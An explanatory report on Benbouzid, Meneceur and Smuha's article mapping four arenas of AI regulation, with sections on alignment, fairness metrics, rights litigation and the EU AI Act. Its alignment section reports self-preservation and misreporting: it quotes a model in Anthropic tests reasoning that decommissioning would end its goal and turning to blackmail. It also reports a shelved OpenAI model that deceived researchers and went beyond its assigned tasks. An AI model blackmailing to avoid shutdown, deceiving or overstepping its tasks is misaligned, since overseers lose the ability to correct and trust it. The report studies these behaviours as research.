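# "Four Shades of AI Regulation": Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha's map of conflicts over controlling AI

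## The article, its authors and its question

"Four Shades of AI Regulation" is an article about the debate over how to control artificial intelligence (AI). Its authors are the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid and the jurists Yannick Meneceur and Nathalie Smuha. *Réseaux*, a French social-science journal on communication and technology, published it on 23 May 2022 as "Quatre nuances de régulation de l'intelligence artificielle". People in this debate disagree about whether the danger lies in a future machine cleverer than its makers or in software that already helps decide who gets a loan. They also disagree about whether engineers, judges or market regulators should deal with it. Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha trace these disagreements to a more basic one about what AI is.

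Their abstract appears in Cairn.info's *Intelligence artificielle et sciences sociales*, a reading list on a French portal for academic journals. In it they place problems of definition "at the heart of normative conflicts", that is, conflicts over what ought to be done. They use "social control" as an umbrella term for the technical, ethical, legal and political means of keeping AI within accepted norms. And they sort the debate into four arenas, settings that each have their own actors, places and norms:

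- transhumanists, who want technology to carry humanity past its biological limits, speculate about superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) and about aligning it with human values;
- researchers hold themselves to account by developing a science of technical certification, which shows by test or measurement that a machine has a required property;
- critics denounce the harm that AI systems do to fundamental rights and want to rebalance power;
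- European regulators govern the market by controlling the safety of AI products and services.

This report often refers to two European bodies with similar names. The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, and its institutions pass laws that bind them. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights and works largely through treaties, which each state may decline to join.

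The authors were writing while Europe was changing its approach to regulating AI. According to *La régulation de l'IA en Europe* (2021), Université Paris-Saclay's announcement of a law conference, European authorities first encouraged soft law, meaning charters and guidelines without legal force, and then turned to binding rules. The turning point was the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties for AI according to risk. The article therefore describes a dispute over a draft, since the EU adopted the final text only in 2024. It also came out six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

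### From three questions to four arenas

The article appeared in a double issue of *Réseaux* (2022/2, no. 232-233) titled "Contrôler l'intelligence artificielle ?" ("Controlling artificial intelligence?"). Benbouzid and the sociologist Dominique Cardon coordinated the issue and wrote its introduction. The issue grew out of their call for papers, *La gouvernance de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, which had a proposal deadline of 29 March 2021. The notion of social control already appears in that call. They wanted studies of the norms that make autonomous machines conform to society or ban them outright, the values behind those norms, and the means of enforcing them.

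In their call, Benbouzid and Cardon asked contributors three questions. One was which modes of regulation are emerging, what is at stake legally and economically, and on what national or supranational scale. Another was how technicians themselves develop ways to make machines fair, explainable and therefore acceptable. The third was what alternatives critical movements propose, what reasons opponents of AI have, and what levers they can use.

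The call's question about technicians matches the article's certification arena almost exactly. The question about critical movements leads to the rights arena, but the call was broader. It invited work on protest movements against particular technologies and on artists who make AI a political matter, and much of that has no obvious place in an arena organised around fundamental rights. The question about regulation was quite open in March 2021. A few weeks later the Commission published its proposal, which gave the question a specific object, European rules for products on a market.

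None of the three questions in the call is about superintelligence. The closest the call comes is a remark that the promises of AI are organised around vague forecasts and anticipated risks. "Four Shades of AI Regulation" therefore makes its largest addition to the programme Benbouzid had drawn up with Cardon by including the superintelligence arena, which is also the arena that a reader interested in European law would least expect.

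The French subtitle is "Une cartographie des conflits de définition" (a map of conflicts of definition). The English subtitle, as given in Cairn.info's *Artificial intelligence and the social sciences*, is "A cartography of normative and definitional conflicts". The English subtitle is more accurate, since the article's thesis is about how the two kinds of conflict connect.

### Two participants and an observer

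Benbouzid comes from the sociology of science. According to La Vie des idées' *Bilel Benbouzid*, a short biography from earlier in his career, he lectured at the Université Paris-Est Marne-la-Vallée and defended a thesis in September 2011 on situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the settings where it happens. He then co-directed a project on how modelling and simulation become a form of expertise that public authorities use to predict events. His later work on predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime, combines the two subjects. "Social control" is an old term in the sociology of crime for the ways a society gets its members to follow its rules, and someone with this background would naturally apply it to machines.

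Meneceur is a French magistrate and inspector of justice who worked on digital policy at the Council of Europe. In his list of publications he describes himself as a "contributing author" of the article, which suggests that Benbouzid led the writing. The list also includes work in which he argued for particular forms of control. In the title of a 2018 chapter, he called a European ethics charter for AI "indispensable", and the Council of Europe adopted such a charter for judicial systems that December. By May 2021 he was arguing, also in a title, that trust in AI in the justice system would come from international regulation. His chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a collective volume on AI law, sets out the Council of Europe's perspective on human rights and AI.

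Smuha is a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to researchportal.be's *Nathalie Smuha*, she was in its Institute for European Law from September 2017 to February 2021 and in its Institute of Private International Law from March 2021. She also coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission convened in 2018 and which published the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. Her own articles go beyond the guidelines' subject matter. In 2020 she wrote about the promise and pitfalls of governing AI through human rights, and in 2021 about harm to society as a whole, as distinct from harm to individuals. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan and the Rule of Law* (2022) she examines how public authorities' use of algorithms can lead to what she calls "algorithmic rule by law".

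Two of the three authors had helped shape the European debate they map, and they knew its rights and market arenas firsthand. None of the three came from alignment research, which shows a little in the abstract's vocabulary. It describes the superintelligence arena as "transhumanist speculations" but the EU's activity simply as "regulation". Many people who work on alignment do not consider themselves transhumanists and would reject this outsider's label, though that is no objection to including the arena in the map.

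### How a definition leads to a controller

Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha's central claim is that definitions of AI are connected to the means of controlling it. The connection could work in steps. A definition picks out an object, and the object suggests a danger. The danger then suggests a person or body competent to control it, who already has certain instruments available. These intermediate steps are this report's reconstruction.

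A case from New York shows how much can depend on how the technology is defined. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the City Council set up a task force in 2017, after pressure from civil society groups, to deal with the city's growing use of AI. Its members could not agree on what counted as an "automated decision system". At one hearing, a city agency objected that the proposed definition was broad enough to include simple calculations such as spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had given up on examining how the city uses such systems and had narrowed its aim to defining which ones should be overseen.

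The definition of "AI" settles a good deal about oversight before anyone debates it. If the broad definition had won, oversight would cover any fixed procedure an agency uses to make decisions about people, even a spreadsheet. The danger would be an unjust official decision, whether or not the software had learned anything from data. Control would fall to someone with authority over every agency, perhaps an ombudsman or a court, and the natural instruments would be disclosure and a right of appeal. Under a narrow definition that covers only machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples), the danger is a biased or unreliable model, and a statistician is the competent person to audit it.

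In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design its own successors. No existing system fits the definition. The danger it suggests is loss of control over the machine, and the people who seem competent to prevent this are those who would build it. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, criticised the literature for taking this step, treating the risks of superintelligence as a technical challenge and neglecting the political one. Someone who starts from Good's definition and someone who starts from New York's can argue about "regulating AI" while talking about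 different machines.

It is unclear, though, whether definitions shape people's positions on regulation or follow from them. The New York agency had an obvious reason to dislike a broad definition, since it would have been among the bodies under oversight. A regulator whose legal powers concern products has a similar reason to see AI as a product. In such cases people start from an interest or a legal instrument and arrive at a definition that suits it. The phrase "at the heart of" fits either direction, but the weaker reading seems safer, namely that much of the conflict is over definitions but is not always caused by them. People who agree on a definition can also remain in conflict. Two people may both call face recognition AI, both worry about surveillance, and still disagree about whether to ban it. The thesis explains why whole camps misunderstand one another better than it explains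 why members of the same camp disagree.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews the metaphors and analogies that people use for AI and how these shape policy. Metaphors work by persuasion, but a statutory definition determines which systems a duty covers and which companies can ignore it. This is one reason disputes over definitions intensify once people expect binding law.

### What it means to map a controversy

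Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha describe their work as a mapping of "places, actors and approaches". The phrase belongs to the sociology of controversies, a method associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. The researcher takes a dispute that is still open and, without first deciding who is right, records who takes part, where they meet and publish, and what kinds of proof and remedy they accept. For AI, the places might be a machine-learning conference, a philosophy institute or a parliamentary committee.

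This restraint has to extend to the definition of AI. In *Robots vs algorithmes*, a study of press coverage in the same issue, Crépel and Cardon (2022) chose the neutral term "calculating agent" so that they could follow how the people in their material define the technology. The same reason applies to a map of regulation. If the three authors had started from the Commission's draft definition, the superintelligence arena would have looked like science fiction and been left out, while Good's definition would have made most of European law seem irrelevant.

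A later article in *Réseaux*, by Valérie Beaudouin and Winston Maxwell, shows why the notion of an arena is useful. It follows the dispute over Compas, software that American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that Compas was biased against Black people. Data scientists treated this as a problem about fairness criteria and found that the criteria are incompatible with one another. People in criminal justice, a much more mixed group, asked how judges actually use the scores. Both groups were responding to ProPublica's article, but they took up different problems because people in each arena had their own idea of a good question.

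Benbouzid and Cardon required every contribution to rest on fieldwork or an explicit corpus. "Four Shades of AI Regulation" draws on what its abstract calls "the debates around the issues of AI regulation". Its map therefore shows which dangers people argue about and where, but does not measure how large or likely those dangers are. An arena's position on the map does not indicate whether the fears voiced there are justified.

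### The four arenas side by side

The table below shows the chain from definition to instrument for each arena. Entries in plain type are stated in the article's abstract, while those in italics are reconstructed from what participants in the arena have written and from descriptions of the arena. One such description, for the market arena, is Stellenbosch University's *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, which describes the AI Act as a set of "horizontal" rules, which apply across all sectors, with four categories of risk.

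| Arena | What AI means there | The danger | Who controls | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and alignment | Superintelligence | Dangers of superintelligence; *above all, loss of human control* | *The people who design the machines* | Alignment with human values |
| Technical certification | *A model whose behaviour researchers can measure* | *Unfair, unexplainable or unreliable results* | Researchers, who hold themselves accountable | Technical certification of machines |
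| Fundamental rights | AI systems with harmful effects; *chiefly those that states and companies already use on people* | Harm to fundamental rights | *Rights organisations, courts and human-rights bodies* | Denunciation and a rebalancing of power; *bans and legal remedies* |
| Market regulation | Products and services | *Unsafe products on the European market* | European regulators; *also manufacturers and those who assess their products* | Safety control; *duties that rise with the category of risk* |

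The English abstract has "security" where the table has "safety". French uses *sécurité* for both, and European product law is concerned with safety.

In practice, the same groups appear in several rows. The French paper *The issues of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* calls the AI Act the first binding legal project in the field. It lists those who joined the discussion of the Act: the European institutions, scientific associations, AI developers, the large American technology companies and human-rights organisations. A rights organisation that wants to influence the Act has to argue about products and risk categories, whatever it thinks AI is.

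The three authors soon returned to the market arena. The programme of a 2022 EHESS conference in Paris, *L'IA au prisme des sciences humaines et sociales*, lists a joint paper by them for 13 October, a socio-legal analysis of the AI Act. Its title translates roughly as "The installation of the market as the dogmatic basis of AI control", where "dogmatic" is a legal term for founding doctrine. They had published their map of four arenas less than five months earlier, and were now apparently asking whether the market arena had begun to set the terms for the other three.

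## Controlling the machine: superintelligence and technical certification

Years before the European Commission proposed rules for AI products, two groups of researchers were working on ways to build control into the machine itself. One group worries about machines far more capable than people. The other tests the statistical software that banks, courts and employers already use.

### Why a capable machine might resist correction

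The superintelligence arena rests on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at achieving goals. He argues that almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not share human goals. He also argues that some intermediate steps help with nearly every goal, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and gathering resources. His best-known example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

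The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more everyday version in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect its off switch even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In both versions, the problem arises when engineers specify a goal that leaves out something people care about. They can notice and correct this mistake in a weak machine, but a very capable one could foresee the correction and act to prevent it. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

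Bostrom's argument requires an AI that pursues goals, makes plans and is competent in many fields. The AI does not have to be conscious, though much of the academic literature obscures this. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion define the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. One paper in the review predicts that machines will develop motives when they become aware of their own mortality. Nobody knows how to test for such awareness.

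The argument is weaker where it moves from competence to goals. A program that answers questions has no obvious final goal to protect. An agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, at least has the goal in its instructions, but experiments are needed to find out whether it would keep that goal against its makers' wishes.

### The charge of transhumanist speculation

Benbouzid, Meneceur and Smuha do not justify the label "transhumanist speculations" in their abstract, but the history of the arena makes it understandable. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. A 2020 French anthology of transhumanism, which appears in the same Cairn.info reading list as their article, has chapters on Vernor Vinge, on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and on Bostrom together with the philosopher Toby Ord. A French social scientist could easily have first encountered these thinkers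 as transhumanists. Those who hope for superintelligence and those who fear it also both assume that machines could greatly surpass human intelligence.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since made a broader version of the charge. They group transhumanism with six other movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the analysis has some foundation but lumps together people as different as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to be lethal, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance faster.

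A better reply is that none of Bostrom's or Russell's premises concerns enhancing human beings, so someone who finds transhumanism repellent can accept all of them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement on superintelligence. A law firm's commentary, DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute* (2025), describes it as a step toward a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. By that December the statement had over 120,000 signatures, including those of Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Oxford Corp's *Mounting Public Support for Superintelligence Bans and Regulation* (2025). People who want to halt superintelligence are not relying on it to take humanity past its biological limits. Many of the ideas did come from transhumanists, but not everyone who now holds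 them is one, and the label has no bearing on whether the ideas are true.

"Speculation" is the more serious half of the charge. Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" ethics, in which a writer supposes that something might happen and then discusses it as though it will. But their review covers only articles in two academic databases as of September 2024, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. AI companies also publish much of their experimental work on their own websites. The review is therefore better evidence about journal articles than about the arena as a whole.

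### Alignment as something to measure

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested for the behaviour that Bostrom and Russell predicted. In one fictional scenario, a model has a strong goal and access to a company's email. The emails show that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model with the goal of serving American interests. Like Russell's coffee robot, the model reasons that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal ("my decommissioning would end my ability to do so"), and it turns to blackmail.

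The researchers wanted to know what kind of training removes this behaviour. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of tests, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different data:

- About 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in which an AI declined the unethical option, lowered the rate only to 15%.
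- Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.
- Conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well as that largest set, with about 28 times less data.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer in the conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

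Kutasov and colleagues explain the misbehaviour somewhat differently from Bostrom. They think the model had too little safety training for situations where it acts as an agent, and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its training text, probably from science fiction. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The experiment makes resistance to shutdown measurable, but it doesn't show whether the model resists because doing so helps it pursue a goal or because it has read many stories about AIs that resist, in which case speculation about rebellious machines has helped to cause the behaviour.

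The measurements have a known weakness. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls such evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Kutasov and colleagues say that the problem of aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved.

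Such results now affect which models a company releases. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the *Wall Street Journal* in reporting that OpenAI made this decision because the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

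In May 2022, most of this arena could reasonably be called "speculation". The word no longer fits deception and overreach in existing agents, which researchers observe and count. The step from these agents to a machine that outperforms its makers in nearly every field is still an inference. OpenAI judged its own product by its own tests, so the case is better evidence that alignment results matter to companies than that the results are right.

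### How fairness becomes a number

In the technical certification arena, the typical machine is a statistical model that scores people, such as applicants for a loan, a job interview or parole. Seven months after "Four Shades of AI Regulation", Benbouzid (2022) published *L'équité dans la machine* ("Fairness in the machine"), a study of the researchers who try to make such models fair. He traces the field to research on privacy, where philosophers and computer scientists were already turning an abstract value into mathematics. He singles out the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Latanya Sweeney as pioneers. Since 2014 the field has had its own series of meetings, now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Participants agree that machines are not morally neutral, and they examine their own assumptions as well as their algorithms.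 This self-examination is probably close to what "Four Shades of AI Regulation" calls researchers' "self-accountability".

To certify that a model is fair, a researcher has to choose the groups to compare, count the model's errors in each, and decide which counts should be equal. The dispute over Compas, which predicts reoffending, shows how much depends on that last decision. ProPublica found that error rates differed between ethnic groups. Northpointe, the company behind Compas, replied with another measure, calibration, which requires predictions to be equally accurate for every group. Benbouzid associates ProPublica's measure with equality of opportunity and Northpointe's with an engineer's idea of efficiency. He credits Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan with the theorem that a model cannot satisfy both.

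A simplified case, in which the software labels each person either high risk or low risk, needs only arithmetic. It uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software labelled low risk.
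- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do *not* reoffend but whom the software labelled high risk.

These quantities always satisfy the following equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the software correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them as high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the FPR, and *N* cancels out.

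In a hypothetical example, the software has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| – with a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| – with a high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

A defender of the software and a critic can both be correct. The defender can say that a high-risk label is right 70% of the time in either group, and the critic can say that people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get that label if they belong to group A.

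Suppose the developer decides to lower group A's false positive rate to 0.075 as well. If PPV stays at 0.7, the false negative rate in group A has to rise to 0.825, so the software misses more than four in five of the people who reoffend. If the false negative rate stays at 0.3, PPV in group A has to rise to about 0.9, and then a high-risk label means something different in each group. As long as the base rates differ and the software sometimes wrongly labels people high risk, it can't equalise all three measures, unless it catches no reoffenders at all. A court can use the calculation to compare the effects of each option, but not to decide whether to care more about people who get a wrong label or about a label that means the same for everyone.

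### Who picks the metric

The base rate in the calculation is also open to dispute. Benbouzid cites developers at Predpol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police, who acknowledged that bias enters their data through the interactions in which crimes get reported. Biased predictions then feed back into the data and reinforce unequal patterns of arrest. Benbouzid argues that if the records reflect an unequal society, bias is more than an error that better methods would remove, and someone has to decide whether the machine should reproduce the inequality or correct it.

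He finds such decisions behind each proposed metric. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defended a metric of equal opportunity partly because it reduces accuracy less than requiring equal outcomes for every group. Benbouzid sees this as also taking a side in an old philosophical debate between equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell drew on European case law to reach a different preference, because they found it closer to comparing outcomes while allowing for context. They want software to give judges the statistics they need, as an early warning, rather than correct discrimination automatically.

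A model can also pass a group test and still treat people badly. It may be fair on average to women and to each age group but unfair to older women, a problem researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". In 2012, Dwork and her colleagues proposed comparing individuals, so that similar people get similar treatment, but this requires someone to define "similar". They thought a regulator might impose the definition or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

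Benbouzid concludes that an acceptable algorithm can only be "reasonably partial", meaning that its designer admits to a point of view and justifies it. This is more honest than claiming neutrality, but such an algorithm is hard to certify. A certificate normally shows a buyer that a product meets a standard, and here people disagree about the standard.

Some of Benbouzid's colleagues are more suspicious. In *From reality to world. A critical perspective on AI fairness*, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué (2022) argue that fairness correction is turning into a "domination regime" that absorbs criticism. A study of explainability, another property that researchers try to build into AI, lends this worry some support. Louis Vuarin and Véronique Steyer interviewed people who design and implement AI in 17 organisations, according to the abstract on Cairn.info. They found that performance indicators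 had largely replaced explanations. The organisations used industry experts to confirm that a model's results looked coherent, and seldom to examine how the model worked.

### Two kinds of machine

Alignment and fairness researchers both treat control as a property of the machine. They train or adjust a system, run it on test cases and report how often it fails. A 3% rate of misconduct in fictional dilemmas and a 7.5% false positive rate are the same kind of evidence, and each is reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble real situations.

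One arena is concerned with controlling autonomous agents, especially future ones, and the other with controlling statistical systems that already sort people. Crépel and Cardon found the same division in the English-language press, according to their abstract on Cairn.info. They distinguish criticism of the injustices algorithms produce from criticism of the autonomy of AI and robots, and the two involve different technologies, people and time frames.

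The difference affects how researchers can test these systems. An agent might behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a model that scores loan applications does not. This is why Kutasov and colleagues point out that they used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario. Fairness researchers can also wait to see who repays a loan or reoffends and then count the mistakes, but people who fear a superintelligence do not expect a chance to try again after a failure.

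In both arenas, researchers pay less attention to the institutions around the machine than to the machine itself. Bareis and colleagues found little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies in the 81 papers they examined. The data scientists who took up the Compas dispute left the courts' use of the scores to others.

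## Controlling power and the market: fundamental rights and European product rules

Lawyers and campaigners in the fundamental-rights arena start with the institution that uses a system and ask what that institution may do to people. The technique behind the system often matters less to them, and a Dutch case shows why. Legislation from 2014 let authorities pool their data in a system called SyRI, which flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil-society organisations sued the state. The state said SyRI did not learn by itself, but it would not disclose the risk model, so the District Court of The Hague could not check that claim. In February 2020 the court set the legislation aside anyway. It found that people had too little insight into how SyRI worked and too few safeguards for their private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

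The judges did not need to know SyRI's error rate, or even whether it counted as AI. A more accurate model would still have been secret. Better engineering can even make matters worse for fundamental rights. Face recognition that works equally well on every skin colour passes a fairness test, but it is also a better tool for tracking demonstrators.

Critics therefore want a ban on uses that violate rights by their nature. For other uses they want remedies, so that people learn when software played a part in a decision, get reasons for the decision, and can complain to someone who can reverse it. They also want collective redress, which lets an organisation sue on behalf of many people, because someone given a bad score in secret may never find out about it.

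Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguished harm to individuals, to groups and to society. All three arise in the SyRI case. An innocent person could face an investigation. The authorities used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, so residents came under suspicion as a group. And everyone in the country lived under a state that picked out suspects by a method no outsider could inspect. Nobody suffers this last harm more than anyone else, so it has no obvious plaintiff. Drawing on environmental law, Smuha argues that people should have access to information, to courts and to public decisions about AI without having to prove that it harmed them personally. According to *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, the gap Smuha described remains. Lund finds that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual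 harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

These demands face two objections. An organisation that can sue without an injured client could also use the courts to reopen a political decision it lost. And a ban on fraud-detection software leaves the decisions to officials, whose hunches can be as biased as a model's output and leave fewer records. Critics of the software can answer the second objection only if they make the same demands of officials who work without it.

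### A human-rights treaty on AI

Meneceur wanted an international instrument. In the subtitle of his 2020 book *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), he calls for international and European regulation. His chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* begins with the Council of Europe's experience of regulating technology, which includes a 1981 convention on the automatic processing of personal data.

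The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has long argued that a binding instrument on AI should cover private actors. Member states negotiated the Framework Convention on AI in a Committee on Artificial Intelligence, together with the EU and non-European countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada. The convention commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

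The convention is weaker on companies than the Assembly wanted. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them (Council of the European Union, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024). For other private actors, a party must "address" the risks but can choose to do so through "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this scope to the setting in which states negotiated.

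The convention requires that people can get enough information to contest a decision in which AI played a substantial part, and that they can complain to an authority. Parties must assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party makes that decision itself. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. They report to a conference of the parties, and the convention has no court of its own.

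The convention is also not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs all three member-state ratifications.

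When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the principles to private actors through the AI Act. Norway declared that it would apply them directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. Under the draft decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Within the EU, a human-rights treaty therefore applies to companies largely through a law about products.

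### How the EU controls an AI product

The AI Act follows a method that the EU already uses for products as different as toys and lifts. Ho-Dac (2023) explains the method's origins in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. In the mid-1980s European lawmakers stopped harmonising every technical detail. They set only "essential requirements", such as those on health and safety, and left the rest to standards bodies. In 2008 the New Legislative Framework strengthened the checks on products before and after they go on sale. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the AI Act remained based on this framework throughout the negotiations.

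For software that scores loan applicants, the procedure has six steps:

1. The provider, meaning the company that develops the software or has it developed, checks whether it meets the definition of an AI system. If it doesn't, the Act imposes no duties.
2. The provider determines the risk class. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and lists high-risk uses in an annex. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on that list.
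3. A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
4. The provider can follow harmonised standards, European technical standards written at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but a system that complies with them benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements they cover.
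5. The provider carries out a conformity assessment. For credit scoring it checks its own work, whereas some biometric systems need an outside assessor, a "notified body".
6. After the system goes on sale, a national market surveillance authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. For banks this is normally the financial supervisor.

The bank that uses the software, the deployer under the Act, must follow the instructions, monitor performance and keep logs. Only a narrow class of deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before use (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). This class includes public bodies and lenders that use high-risk credit scoring.

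In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), Smuha and the legal scholar Karen Yeung argue that the Act leaves critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Lawmakers added remedies that the 2021 proposal lacked. People can complain to a market surveillance authority and can ask a deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions. But the Act creates no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. New EU rules on product liability cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but they do not treat discrimination alone as damage.

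### One credit score, three definitions

Everything in this procedure depends on the first step, and the definition of an AI system changed between the proposal and the final law. Suppose a bank estimates the probability *P* that an applicant will default on a loan:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3 + 2.5*d* + 0.8*m*

Here *d* is the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt repayments, and *m* is the number of payments they missed in the past year. An applicant with *d* = 0.4 and one missed payment has *z* = −1.2, so *P* is about 23%. Without the missed payment, *P* would be about 12%. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, it refuses this applicant because of the missed payment. The numbers are hypothetical, but banks have used this method, logistic regression, for decades.

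One bank might use software to find the weights in the formula (−3, 2.5 and 0.8) by fitting it to 50,000 past loans, while another bank's credit committee happens to choose the same weights by judgement. Both banks will treat any given applicant the same way.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to define AI as software developed with any of the techniques in Annex I, which included machine learning, statistical approaches, and systems based on logic and expert knowledge. This definition clearly covered the fitted model and arguably covered the committee's model as encoded expertise.

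The final Article 3(1) instead describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to a recital, the definition should not cover rules defined solely by people. This excludes the committee's formula, but on an ordinary reading the fitted formula is still covered, because software derived its weights from data.

The Commission made this less certain in its guidelines of February 2025, where it excluded some systems from the definition even though they can infer, because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It mentioned linear and logistic regression, and treated many years of established use as a sign that a system qualifies for this exclusion. A bank could cite this passage to argue that its fitted model is not AI, but the passage concerns systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and it is debatable whether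 a credit score is one of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

| Definition | Weights fitted to past loans | Weights chosen by a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | In | Arguably in |
| Final Article 3(1), 2024 | In, on an ordinary reading | Out |
| Commission guidelines, February 2025 | Arguably out | Out |

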